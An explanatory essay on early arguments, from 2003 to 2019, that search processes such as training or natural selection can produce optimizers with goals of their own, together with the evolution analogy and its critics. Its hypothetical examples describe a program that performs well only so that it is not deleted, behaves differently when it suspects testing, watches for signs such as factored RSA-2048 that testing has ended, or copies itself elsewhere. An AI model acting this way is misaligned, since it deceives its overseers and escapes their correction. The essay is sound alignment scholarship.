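# Early arguments that a search process can produce optimizers with goals of their own, 2003 to 2018

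## What was the early worry about optimizers inside a search?

Developers of modern AI systems find programs by search rather than writing them line by line. They choose a criterion, such as accuracy on a collection of examples, and run a procedure that tries many candidate programs, or adjusts one in many small steps, and keeps what scores best. From 2003 onward a handful of writers, most of them outside academic machine learning, argued that a powerful enough search could produce a program with a goal of its own, which might differ from the one the developers were selecting for. Since 2019 most people in AI safety have called this idea mesa-optimization. The earlier arguments used other terms and often began with subjects far from machine learning, such as natural selection or the theory of ideal prediction.

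Suppose a delivery firm wants software to plan its routes. Its engineers generate a million candidate programs, run each one on last year's orders, keep the one whose routes cost the least, and delete the rest. Most candidates apply fixed rules of thumb, but one contains a model of its surroundings, compares the outputs it could give, and picks whichever will keep it running longest. Because it would be deleted if it lost, this program plans cheap routes, and does so well enough to win. Once the firm has installed it, planning cheap routes serves its goal only as long as the engineers would replace it for planning expensive ones. It may later find a surer way to keep running, such as copying itself to another machine, and the engineers could not have learned of that possibility from the test on last year's orders.

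The argument depends on the fact that a score measures only a program's outputs on past cases. Two programs that give the same outputs on all of last year's orders get the same score, whatever happens inside them. More testing helps if it includes a case where the two would act differently, but a program that understands its situation has a reason to avoid acting differently during testing.

The same gap can arise without any such understanding. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, described an agent trained to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. The agent's reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, but in these mazes, giving 1 for reaching anything red would produce the same rewards. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go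 to the door, or it may cross the maze just as skilfully to reach a red object. In the second case, its competence has carried over to the new setting but its goal has not.

### How this differs from choosing the wrong objective

An older worry about AI is that people will ask for the wrong thing. If the delivery firm leaves accidents out of its cost measure, the cheapest plan may have vans racing through villages, even though the search worked as designed. A better measure would fix this, but it would not solve the problem of the program whose goal is to keep running. Even if the firm wrote down exactly what it values, its engineers would still be choosing among programs by their outputs on a finite set of past orders.

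Hubinger and colleagues gave the two problems their current names. Outer alignment means matching the training objective to what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means matching the learned program's goal to the training objective. They applied the distinction to corrigibility, the property of tolerating or helping with correction by one's programmers. Even if directly optimizing some objective would make a system corrigible, training on that objective might produce a system that optimizes something else and is not corrigible. The two problems also interact, because a learned program that is not an optimizer may never push a flawed objective to an extreme. Preventing inner optimizers could therefore make some mistakes in the objective less dangerous.

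Yudkowsky put the inner problem in a very general form in a reply that the investor Steve Jurvetson posted for him in *Can friendly AI evolve?*. Yudkowsky argued that any process that selects for things correlated with its criterion will fail to preserve the criterion itself in what it produces. That claim is too strong, because the maze agent might have learned to seek doors, and selection would then have preserved its criterion. The maze case supports only the weaker claim that success on past cases does not guarantee that the criterion survived.

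### The basic terms

A search process is any procedure that selects among candidates by a criterion. Natural selection is one, and so is gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network step by step to reduce its errors. Bayesian updating over programs is also a search process, which shifts weight towards those that predicted the data well.

An optimizer is a system that steers outcomes towards a goal by selecting among options. The earlier writers mostly used the word in this loose sense. Hubinger and colleagues used a narrower definition, which requires the system to search internally through possible outputs or plans and rank them by an explicitly represented objective. They gave the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, so the optimizer is the person who designed it. On their definition, behaviour alone cannot show whether something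 is an optimizer. They also admitted in a footnote that internal search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for what they feared, the coherent pursuit of a bad goal.

In this literature, a "consequentialist" is a reasoner that chooses its outputs for their expected effects on things it cares about; the term does not refer to moral theory. An ordinary chess program is an optimizer, since it searches for moves that lead to a win, but its goal concerns only the game. The route planner that plans well so that the engineers will keep it is a consequentialist in the full sense, because it chooses its outputs partly to influence what people do.

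A subagent is a goal-pursuing part that an agent contains or creates, on purpose or not. In Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, Yudkowsky gave the name "daemon" to an optimizer that arises inside a system under heavy optimization. The article proposes, as one safeguard, that an AI create only subagents that share all its goals and safety properties. This safeguard assumes an AI that is already intelligent and might watch for the danger. Hubinger and colleagues mostly considered a different case, in which the inner optimizer is the entire trained network and the process that produced it is a simple algorithm that cannot do so.

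Distributional shift is a change between the cases on which a search tested its candidates and the cases the winner meets later. Blue doors are an obvious example, but the change can be very slight. Hubinger and colleagues listed a longer running time, a larger store of memories, and the end of the adjustments that training makes to a network. They also included the appearance of the factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor during training, though someone may manage it later. A program looking for a sign that testing has ended would therefore have many to choose from. In their view, the shift only reveals that the program had the wrong goal all along.

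### The universal prior

Several of the early arguments concern an idealised search that ignores the cost of computing. It rests on the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s as a way of assigning a weight to every possible explanation before seeing any data. Fix a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and write programs as strings of 0s and 1s in such a way that no program is the beginning of another. A program of length L gets the weight 2^−L, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The weight of a string x is then the sum over all the programs that output it:

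M(x) = Σ 2^−L(p), summed over every program p whose output begins with x.

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program that is 10 bits shorter than another weighs 2^10, or 1,024, times as much.

Solomonoff induction turns these weights into predictions. After each observation, it discards every program whose output disagrees with the data. It then predicts the next bit by comparing the total weight of the remaining programs that output 1 with that of those that output 0. No computer can do this exactly, because no general method can determine whether a running program will ever print the required bit. Theorists use Solomonoff induction as a standard of perfect prediction from data.

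Suppose that two programs, one of 300 bits and one of 310, have both reproduced all the data so far, and that all other programs have negligible weight. If the two disagree about the next bit, Solomonoff induction gives the shorter program's answer a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9 per cent. The figure would be the same if both had been right on a longer record. As with the delivery firm, past data cannot separate candidates that agree on it, so something else has to, and here that is program length. The prior also covers every program, including programs that simulate whole worlds with reasoning beings in them. Christiano later built on this when he claimed that the universal prior is malign, meaning that such beings could partly choose its predictions.

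### The people, the places and the dates

Most of this work appeared outside journals. SL4 was a mailing list on the far future of technology. Messages there could be combative, as was Yudkowsky's reply of 10 May 2003 to Bill Hibbard, who had accused the Singularity Institute, later MIRI, of overlooking politics in its plans for safe AI. LessWrong is a community blog that grew out of Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias. Arbital hosted short explanatory pages, many of them by Yudkowsky on AI alignment. MIRI's Agent Foundations Forum published technical notes by MIRI researchers and their correspondents.

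Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute and coined the term "Friendly AI" in 2001. Wei Dai, a pioneer of cryptocurrency, wrote on SL4 and later on LessWrong. Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who worked at OpenAI for part of this period, published many of his arguments on his own blogs. Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, also at MIRI, worked on the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

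The main works appeared in this order:

- 31 December 2003: Wei Dai, *"friendly" humans?*, on SL4.
- 2008: Yudkowsky, *Measuring Optimization Power*, and in the same year Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate on the growth of machine intelligence.
- 2015: Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, *Corrigibility*.
- Probably 2016: Yudkowsky, *Optimization daemons*, on Arbital.
- 30 November 2016: Christiano, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*
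- 11 February 2017: Taylor, *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*
- 23 February 2017: Taylor, *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*.
- 2017: Taylor, *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*.
- March 2018: Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.
- By mid-May 2018: Christiano, *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?*
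- October 2018: Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*.
- Late 2018: Demski and Garrabrant, *Embedded Agency*.
- 11 June 2019: Hubinger and colleagues, *Risks from Learned Optimization*.

LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates the Arbital page only to "probably in 2016." The list's long gap after 2003 is more striking. In *My 2003 post on the evolutionary argument for AI*, Wei Dai recalled that hardly anyone noticed his message and that he largely forgot it himself. He thinks MIRI probably reinvented the idea around 2016, and he remembers thinking it was new when he heard people at a MIRI workshop talk about inner and outer alignment. This is one man's hedged recollection, but it counts against reading the list as a single tradition in which each writer built on the last.

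Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, looked back on the period with admiration. He counted the idea that a learned policy could have goals separate from its training objective among the community's important insights, and he believes its later success has made its novelty hard to appreciate. He gave the idea one sentence and named no originator. He now works in agent foundations, the line of research that MIRI began, and acknowledged that readers could suspect him of promoting his own field. Dai's surprise at meeting his own idea again supports Ngo on its novelty. It fits less well with Ngo's claim that this community was unusually good at building new ideas on simple ones, since this idea seems to have gone unused for more than a decade. In a comment on the retrospective, Dai objected that Ngo had put too little emphasis on how bad people are at strategy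 and philosophy, including people at MIRI.

### The change of vocabulary in 2019

In their 2019 paper, Hubinger, Garrabrant and three colleagues replaced "daemon" with "mesa-optimizer". They chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" because a mesa-optimizer sits one level below the training process, whereas a meta-optimizer sits one level above it. They said they hoped to supplant the older term, which had come out of discussions of humans and evolution and, they thought, led people to picture the inner optimizer as too human. They credited Yudkowsky's Arbital page for the older framework. They cited Christiano's 2016 post on the universal prior for the suggestion that the shortest program that solves a task might itself be an optimizer, and his 2018 post for a conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem cannot be one. They kept evolution as an analogy but did not expect it to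 survive close scrutiny. They did not cite Dai's message, Taylor's posts or *Embedded Agency*, although they thanked Demski and Christiano for comments. The new term caught on. Editors of the LessWrong Wiki rewrote the entry on daemons as one on mesa-optimization, and in April 2022 Scott Alexander used the paper as his main source for *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, an explanation for the general readers of his blog.

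## Why did natural selection and humans become the standard example?

The comparison with evolution that gave "daemon" its human associations goes back at least to December 31, 2003, when Wei Dai asked in a message to SL4 why humans are not faithful servants of their genes. Birth rates in whole societies had fallen below replacement level, even though these societies were richer than any before them. Dai wrote as if genes had built brains in the hope that the brains would stay friendly to them. This figure of speech put genes in the place of an AI's builders and humans in the place of the AI.

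### Dai's message of 2003

In Dai's account, genes had two ways of keeping humans friendly to them, hardwired desires and a system of mutually supporting philosophies, learned in childhood, that gave people reasons to serve their genes. He thought the best of these philosophies that evolution had produced was belief in a God who wants humans to be fertile.

Both had failed, because birth control let people satisfy their desires without having children, and the philosophies were losing to what Dai called parasitic memes. "Meme" is Richard Dawkins's word for an idea that spreads from mind to mind. In *Memes*, he quoted a comparison of a meme to a virus that uses a cell to spread itself. Dai argued that since the printing press, better communications had let these parasitic memes change faster than genes and the older, protective beliefs could respond.

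He expected a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to get around any desires or constraints its builders hardwired. It might also find their reasons for being kind to humans silly. He took some comfort in the fact that an AI, unlike a person, need not depend on memes to function. Its builders could choose to make only one superintelligence, or stop several from talking to each other, especially about philosophy. If one AI consisted of several internal agents, the builders could try to make the channels between them unsuitable for passing on memes.

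Dai republished the message in 2026 and judged that it had aged well apart from these closing proposals. He thinks MIRI later reinvented the idea, but his version differs from the later one in two ways. His humans start out friendly to their genes and stop being so because of technology and argument, whereas in the later version the search never gave the optimizer the right goal. He also wrote of desires that "we place on" an AI, as if programmers would install them directly, so in his comparison a search produces the humans but not the AI. The LessWrong Wiki credits him with "a similar idea", which seems fair.

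Dai's explanation of falling birth rates is also open to dispute. One commenter on the 2026 post pointed to John Calhoun's experiments, in which crowded but well-fed rodents also stopped reproducing normally, without any memes or birth control. Others doubted Calhoun's results and argued that people in modern cities have more privacy than hunter-gatherers did. If crowding explains the decline, Dai loses much of his evidence about memes, but his point about birth control still holds, because people plainly use it to satisfy a desire without having children.

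### Evolution as a way of building AI

Yudkowsky treated the subject as a question about engineering methods. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he contrasted building a safe AI with what he called the easier problem of wiping out the human species. He listed one ingredient of the easier problem as a system that modifies itself partly at random and keeps no fixed target, and gave directed evolution as his example.

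In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter drafted in 2006 and published in 2008, Yudkowsky defined an optimization process as a system that hits small targets in large search spaces, which covers natural selection as well as minds. He wrote that natural selection had produced humans by retaining chance mutations, and that researchers might produce an AI in a similar way, by accumulating working algorithms without understanding how the combination works. In that passage, he worried that the researchers would still feel sure the AI was friendly. He did not mention that humans had ended up with goals of their own.

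He came closer to the inner problem near the end of the chapter, where he objected to evolutionary programming, a technique that produces programs through random variation and selection. The resulting code usually does what people ask in the circumstances they tested, but it may also do something else. He thought this made the technique unsuitable for building an AI that must keep a stable target.

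Yudkowsky had no separate category for this problem. He divided failures into technical ones, in which an AI does not work the way its builders think, and philosophical ones, in which the builders try to build the wrong thing. His example of a technical failure was Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a system to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then have an AI bring about as much of it as possible. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means, with one particular algorithm. Seven years after the chapter appeared, Nate Soares of MIRI used the same proposal to illustrate a badly specified goal. These writers did not yet draw a firm line between choosing the wrong objective and getting an optimizer that pursues an objective other than the one chosen.

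### The essays of 2007

Between drafting and publishing the chapter, Yudkowsky wrote two short essays that gave the comparison most of its lasting content. He took the title of *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. They had argued that natural selection cannot adjust an organism's behaviour to its particular situation and can only leave it with adaptations that worked for its ancestors. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* pointed out that if taste buds aimed at fitness, people with too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

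Yudkowsky distinguished the cause of an adaptation from its present form and effects. A screwdriver exists because someone designed it, but the metal contains no record of the plan, and a child can use the tool as a chisel. Similarly, people have taste buds for sugar because ancestors who liked it reproduced more successfully, but a taste bud contains no instruction to produce descendants. The essay is about biology and does not mention AI.

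In *Thou Art Godshatter*, also from 2007, Yudkowsky asked why natural selection had not produced people who cared only about inclusive genetic fitness. This counts the copies of its genes that an organism passes on through its offspring and relatives who share them. Such people would have sex only to reproduce, and would stop eating sweets once sweets began to reduce their fitness. He thought they were possible in principle. They would not need a separate drive to eat, because they would know that starving prevents reproduction.

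He explained their absence mainly by the order in which abilities evolved. For millions of years no animal could foresee that eating fat now would help a child live through the winter, so selection favoured brains that found fatty food rewarding and learned how to get it. When human ancestors could reason about consequences more generally, they used this ability to get what they already found rewarding. Rebuilding the brain around the single goal of reproductive success would have been a much larger change, and natural selection cannot redesign a whole system at once. The goal would also have been little use without a good theory of what leads to reproductive success, which biologists began to work out only in the last century.

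Yudkowsky wrote that evolution's "optimization criterion did not successfully quine" (a quine is a program that prints its own code). He stressed that the criterion was completely uniform, since selection favours a trait only to the extent that it increases fitness. The criterion was neither incomplete nor badly specified, yet the search still produced creatures who wanted other things. Of these early texts, this is the first to describe clearly an optimizer whose goal differs from the criterion that selected it. Yudkowsky was glad of the result, because it gave people music and chocolate to care about. He attributed much of the mismatch to evolution being "stupid in an absolute sense", and suggested that another billion years of selection might produce true fitness maximizers. His account therefore leaves open whether a more capable search would fail in the same way.

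### Soares's use of contraception

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, applied the example to AI in a few lines of his introduction. When people learn that sex is pleasurable because it led to reproduction, they do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. For similar reasons, he argued, an AI that could work out what its makers intended would not automatically act on it, so they would have to build it to do so.

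Most of Soares's paper concerns a different design from the one the evolution story suggests. He imagined programmers deliberately building an optimizer that predicts the outcomes of its possible actions, rates them, and takes the action with the best result. Only the ratings would be learned, from labelled examples. He compared the danger with an old machine-learning parable about a program trained to tell photographs of woods hiding tanks from photographs of empty woods. The photographer had taken one set on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, so the program learned to judge brightness instead. Similarly, a system trained on examples of happy people might give high ratings to machines that imitate happy people, if nobody included such machines in the examples and labelled them as worthless. As with the maze agent that learned to seek red things, the examples don't settle the goal,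 but here people built the optimizer on purpose.

Soares mentioned an optimizing search that had surprised its makers. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had used a genetic algorithm, a simple imitation of natural selection, to design an oscillating circuit. The circuit it found met the criterion by using the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplifying signals from nearby machines. But a circuit has no goals, and neither does a program that sorts photographs by brightness. None of these writers had an artificial example of a search that had produced a planner with aims of its own. Natural selection had produced such planners in humans, and readers could confirm what humans want by considering their own desires.

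Others had also already argued the biological half of the case, so writers on AI needed to add only the second half. An essay in Discover listed contraception, celibacy and the adoption of unrelated children as evidence against the theory that the human brain is a fitness maximizer, a view the author associated with 1970s sociobiology. In a line from *The Moral Animal* (1994) that Wax quoted in a review, Robert Wright described modern people watching television and drinking beer under the influence of feelings suited to a small hunter-gatherer population.

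### The argument in steps

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, a later critique, reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion. Evolution optimized humans for genetic fitness, humans did not end up pursuing it, and so developers who optimize an AI for something should not expect the AI to pursue that thing. Written out more fully, the argument has seven premises:

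1. Natural selection is a search process with a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness.
2. It produced human brains, which are optimizers, since they compare possible actions and choose among them by what they want.
3. People want many things that accompanied fitness in their ancestors' surroundings, but they do not want fitness itself.
4. In those surroundings, people who wanted these things behaved much as they would have if they had wanted fitness, so selection had little to correct.
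5. In new surroundings the two kinds of behaviour differ, and people use their intelligence to get what they want even at a cost to their fitness.
6. People who learn about natural selection do not then adopt fitness as their goal.
7. Training an AI resembles natural selection in the respects that led to this result.

If all seven hold, training an AI on some objective could produce a system that skilfully pursues something else. It might behave well until its surroundings change, and it would not correct itself merely by finding out what its developers had wanted. Each part of the biological story has a counterpart in training:

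| Natural selection | Training an AI | The taste for sugar |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among gene variants | Training, for example by gradient descent | Ancestors who liked sugar left more descendants |
| Inclusive genetic fitness | Training objective | Copies of the genes behind the taste |
| Genome | Learned parameters, the numbers that training adjusts | Genes for taste buds and their links to reward |
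| Human desires | Inner goal of the learned program | Wanting sweet food |
| Ancestral surroundings | Training data | Scarce calories, with apples and roast rabbit |
| Modern life | Deployment, meaning use after training | Cheap chocolate and constant advertising |

The genome fits its counterpart least well, because it only builds a brain, which then does its own learning.

Suppose one of our ancestors eats apples in autumn because they taste sweet. A second, hypothetical ancestor wants descendants, and eats the apples knowing that the sugar will become fat that lasts until spring, when it is time to mate. Both survive the winter and have the same number of children, so natural selection does not favour the second over the first. A brain that simply likes sugar is also much easier to evolve, and that is the kind people inherited.

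Humans now live near shops that sell ice cream, which contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything their ancestors could find. People who like sweet things are very good at working out how to get it. Similarly, Scott Alexander wrote in *Willpower, Human and Machine* that evolution gave him hunger, but he worked out for himself how to open the fridge and find the cheese. Yudkowsky traced how chocolate leads people to overeat, get fat, have fewer dates and reproduce less. Someone who cared only about reproductive fitness would not eat a cookie unless they were starving.

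Knowing why he liked chocolate did not stop Yudkowsky from liking it. The remedies he would accept were redesigning the chocolate or his own biochemistry so that chocolate did him less harm. For the maze agent, redness corresponds to sugar, because it accompanied reward throughout training.

Contraception is a starker example of the same point, because it prevents reproduction but leaves the pleasure of sex. The change of surroundings was less sudden than the phrase "modern life" suggests, though. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* dates the earliest forerunners of condoms to at least 5,000 years ago.

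Yudkowsky and Soares still used both cases in the online supplement to their 2025 book. In *A lot of people want kids*, they wrote that whenever technology has offered people more of what they like, such as tasty food or sex without reproduction, humanity has accepted. Soares had earlier tried to separate the biological claim from the conclusion he wanted to draw from it, in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He hoped it was uncontroversial that people do not literally optimize for genetic fitness and regularly give some of it up for other things. He recognised that his second claim was more debatable, that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness.

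## How much does the evolution comparison prove about AI?

The evolution comparison can support the conclusion that a search can produce an optimizer whose goal differs from the search's own criterion, because one clear case is enough to establish that. It does little to support the more ambitious conclusion that training a powerful AI will probably produce such an optimizer, and that its goals will be bad for people. One case doesn't show how often something happens, just as a single plane crash proves that planes can crash but doesn't reveal the accident rate.

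Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a hostile post written after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025, grants that a process that selects by some criterion may produce something with other goals, but it holds that nothing much stronger follows. One reader commented that the underlying argument doesn't need biology, because a low error rate in training does not show what a system will do in unfamiliar conditions. On this view, natural selection is one piece of evidence for a general point, and most of the dispute is about how good that evidence is.

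### What the search adjusts

Natural selection affects behaviour only through genomes and the brains they build, whereas gradient descent directly changes the parameters that produce an AI's behaviour. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, therefore proposed a different mapping, in which the genome corresponds to the code that engineers write, learning within a lifetime corresponds to training, and an adult's thinking corresponds to the trained program. Engineers take the place of evolution in this mapping, because Byrnes expected people to design the learning algorithm of a human-level AI themselves, as they had designed every learning algorithm he knew of. He still wrote that both his mapping and the evolution analogy involve very difficult inner alignment problems.

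Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) went further. "Sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its good behaviour does not. Pope traced humans' sudden rise, the apparent precedent, to a peculiarity of evolution. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates before natural selection makes one. Nearly all of that learning was lost at death until culture let people pass some of it on. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

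Pope argued that no sensible developer would give an inner learner a billion times more computing than the process that shapes it, and then keep deleting the result. He imagined a carmaker called EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, so other carmakers can learn nothing from its accidents.

Most of this concerns the speed of human progress, but Pope also made an objection about goals. The usual comparison treats ancestral life as training and modern life as deployment. However, no individual lived through both, and each modern person learned what to want in modern surroundings. Pope therefore regarded ancestral and modern humans as two training runs of the same learning system on different data. If he is right, the taste for chocolate is a poor example of a trained system going wrong on new inputs.

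Pope's critics did not accept that this makes evolution worthless as evidence. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objected that if understanding the mechanism behind a case disqualified it, people would have to discard most arguments from past cases. That is a fair objection to the claim of no evidence, although other carmakers do learn less from a car's explosion once they know a landmine caused it. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* called part of Pope's account of evolutionary history misleading, particularly the passage saying that what animals learn dies with them. This weakens his explanation of human progress more than his point about training runs.

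Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, set out a version of the other side's case that does apply to training runs. Humans generate ideas, keep the ones that hold up and build on them, and in this way they have changed their own environment with inventions such as video games and hormonal birth control. An AI that could do the same would create options that its training never covered, even if nobody moved it to a new environment and it never stopped learning.

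Pope preferred to compare AI training with how a person learns. This comparison draws on billions of cases, whereas the human species evolved only once, and the results look less alarming. Someone who grew up enjoying the company of dogs, for example, rarely wants a world without them. But people also come to want things other than the reward that trained them. Most parents would refuse to press a button that stimulated their brain's reward circuits more strongly than anything else could if it would also kill their child. Reward helped teach them to love the child, but they now want the child to live, even if that means less reward.

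How much the choice of comparison matters depends on how far genes determine what people want, which is unsettled. Answering CuriousApe11's 2023 question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, Byrnes wrote that evolution had mostly designed a learning algorithm. He contrasted this view with the school of Steven Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby, who give learning within a lifetime a smaller role, and he placed Yudkowsky and Soares nearer to that school. If genes settle much of what people want, natural selection has shaped human goals fairly directly, and the original comparison is closer than Pope allows.

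Yudkowsky and Soares have since accepted that the genome makes a difference, but they think it makes matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their book, they noted that natural selection had to encode its results in about 3 billion DNA bases, roughly 750 megabytes. Looking like a good friend helped our ancestors survive, and with so little room, the simplest way to make people look like good friends was to make them good friends. Gradient descent has room for a vast number of separate patterns of conversation, so it can produce an AI that acts friendly without being a friend. They added that even if evolution ran again from something like a jellyfish, it would almost certainly not produce human values.

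This is a good argument against expecting an AI to turn out kind because humans did. It also limits what pessimists can conclude from the human case. If the outcome depends so heavily on the details of the search, how far human desires diverge from fitness is a poor guide to how far an AI's goals would diverge from its training objective under gradient descent.

### Whether fitness was ever the target

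Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) disputes the premise that natural selection has a single criterion. Sotala imagined a breeder who likes light-coloured moths choosing among 100 of them: 36 with two copies of a "light" gene variant, 48 with one copy, and 16 with none. The breeder lets all the moths with two copies reproduce, three quarters of those with one, and half of those with none. If each moth that reproduces contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the 120 copies of the light variant become 5,400, and the 80 copies of the dark variant become 2,600. Dividing each variant's new count by its old one gives a fitness of 45 for light and 32.5 for dark.

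The breeder wanted light moths and never aimed at those numbers, which only measure how strongly the choice favoured one variant. The arithmetic is the same if birds do the choosing instead. *Concepts of fitness and selection* supports Sotala by examining four definitions of fitness and arguing that, under each, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection.

The traits that natural selection favours also change. Dark moths spread when soot blackened English cities, and light ones returned when the air cleared. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. Bushes that grow trunks shade their neighbours and take over, but once every plant has a trunk, they all put energy into wood that could have gone into fruit. Developers who train an AI to classify pictures keep the same criterion throughout, so Sotala expected the AI to match that criterion more closely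 than humans match the criterion of fitness.

Sotala also thought people had mostly kept the traits selection favoured in them: enjoying sex, wanting children and looking after them. People had long limited their families by infanticide or neglect, so contraception did not suddenly break the link between sex and family size. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, who can put children to work. On his account, people in rich countries may be weighing children against other things much as foragers did.

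A reader who replied to Sotala agreed with most of his facts and conceded that calling fitness "the objective" is loose wording, but still found natural selection a reasonable analogy. The criterion for success can change in AI training, as it does in evolution. When several systems train against one another, each one's improvement changes what earns the others a reward.

Soares had addressed a similar objection in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. He agreed that evolution cannot want anything, but did not find this reassuring. Even if evolution had wanted people to stick to their genes, he argued, people would not particularly care, and an AI might be just as indifferent to what its makers wanted.

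Describing the target as whatever traits selection favoured is also risky. If people define evolution's target as whatever humans turn out to want, no search could ever produce a mismatch. A critic in the debate under *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* made this point about another attempt to redefine the target. Sotala's correction is still useful because it stops people from treating fitness as an instruction that brains disobeyed. But it doesn't change the fact that selection rewarded certain behaviour and produced desires that can lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

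A more damaging objection is that natural selection never had a chance to produce people who wanted fitness. Hubinger and colleagues had noted in 2019 that early humans could not infer the existence of DNA from what they saw, so they would have needed an inborn model of it to want genetic fitness. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* calls it plainly impossible for genes to ensure that an organism grows up to want something so abstract in every environment. Evolution's failure at an impossible task is weak evidence about an easier one, and language models do encounter human ideas of kindness and honesty throughout their training data. Yudkowsky and Soares replied that a system can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. They are right that a system can understand a value without holding it. But AI developers still have an advantage that evolution lacked, because a system can hardly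 adopt a goal it cannot represent.

### Whether humans count as a success

In *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023), Jacob Cannell accepted a measure much like fitness and argued that humans had done extremely well by it, scoring more than 10,000 where a typical great ape species scores 1. He added that if intelligence regularly broke the link between minds and reproduction, archaeologists should have found the ruins of other species that became clever and died out. This inference is weak, because there would also be no ruins if no earlier species had become clever enough to build a city.

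Cannell was answering Soares's account, in which apes eat because they are hungry and invent condoms once they have become human and can reason about fitness. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023) took up the same passage in response. One critic objected that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the size of the population. Suppose gene A helps its carriers reproduce slightly more, but each copy makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the opposite effects. A will spread to the whole species and B will disappear, even if the species then dies out. A large population therefore doesn't prove that its members have done what selection favours.

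Cannell replied that selection also acts on whole groups and species, and that humans are not a failure on any reasonable measure. He is right that humans have multiplied so far, but that does not show what people are trying to achieve. Soares tested this directly by asking whether you would agree to die if something then used your atoms to maximise the fitness of your genes. Anyone who cared only about fitness would gladly accept.

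Another of Soares's tests is less convincing. He asked whether parents would mind if their children moved to silicon and no longer had genomes. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that natural selection acts on inherited traits, whatever encodes them, so parents who wanted their traits to live on in silicon might not be far from caring about fitness.

Commenters on Cannell's post also argued about falling birth rates. One observed that people with the most freedom to choose often have fewer children, while another expected groups with larger families to replace them. If so, natural selection corrects the mismatch over many generations, as some family lines die out. That would be little help to developers if their first serious failure was irreversible. Cannell's case shows that a mismatch need not lead to disaster quickly, but it doesn't show what would happen if an optimizer became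 powerful enough to stop that correction.

### Whether developers can do better

Yudkowsky and Soares's September 2025 book raised the stakes of this dispute. According to *IABIED Book Review*, they hold that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book's fourth chapter uses evolution to argue that training does not give models the goals developers train for. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* responded to that chapter by proposing that training a model for a task is more like selective breeding than natural selection in the wild.

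Other critics of the book listed things that developers can do and evolution could not. Developers can try to produce a system that keeps its intended goal in unfamiliar surroundings, and test it in many situations, including some designed to make it misbehave. They can shape a single mind in fine detail and use tools that partly reveal how it works. They can also train it not to seek power or copy itself, whereas natural selection strongly favored reproduction.

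One defender replied that the book's argument was never meant to rest on evolution alone. On his reading, the human case and several examples from AI show only that the link between training and preferences is complicated. The pessimism, he thinks, comes from further claims that some complications are hard to detect or repair, and that others appear only after an AI has reflected for a long time, changed itself or built a successor. Critics doubted that many readers of a popular book would notice this structure. Even so, this version of the argument is stronger, because it doesn't rely on one biological case to establish how hard the problem is.

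Selective breeding also leaves out how an AI's options may grow. A chatbot can do little except answer questions, but a far more capable system might be able to run its own technology and ignore its developers. The developers could not easily test in advance how it would use those options, because it might not believe it really had them. Similarly, if researchers told a volunteer that she was now emperor of the galaxy, she would not believe them, and her behaviour would not show what she would do with the power.

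In his 2025 review, Byrnes also thought evolution a poor analogy for AI training, but he kept this concern without relying on blind selection. He imagined a designer who deliberately gives humans their inborn drives. Her design for taste works well for the foods she has in mind, but she does not foresee ice cream. The problem can therefore arise even with a designer, although a real one could watch how people react to the first ice cream and revise her design, if they still let her.

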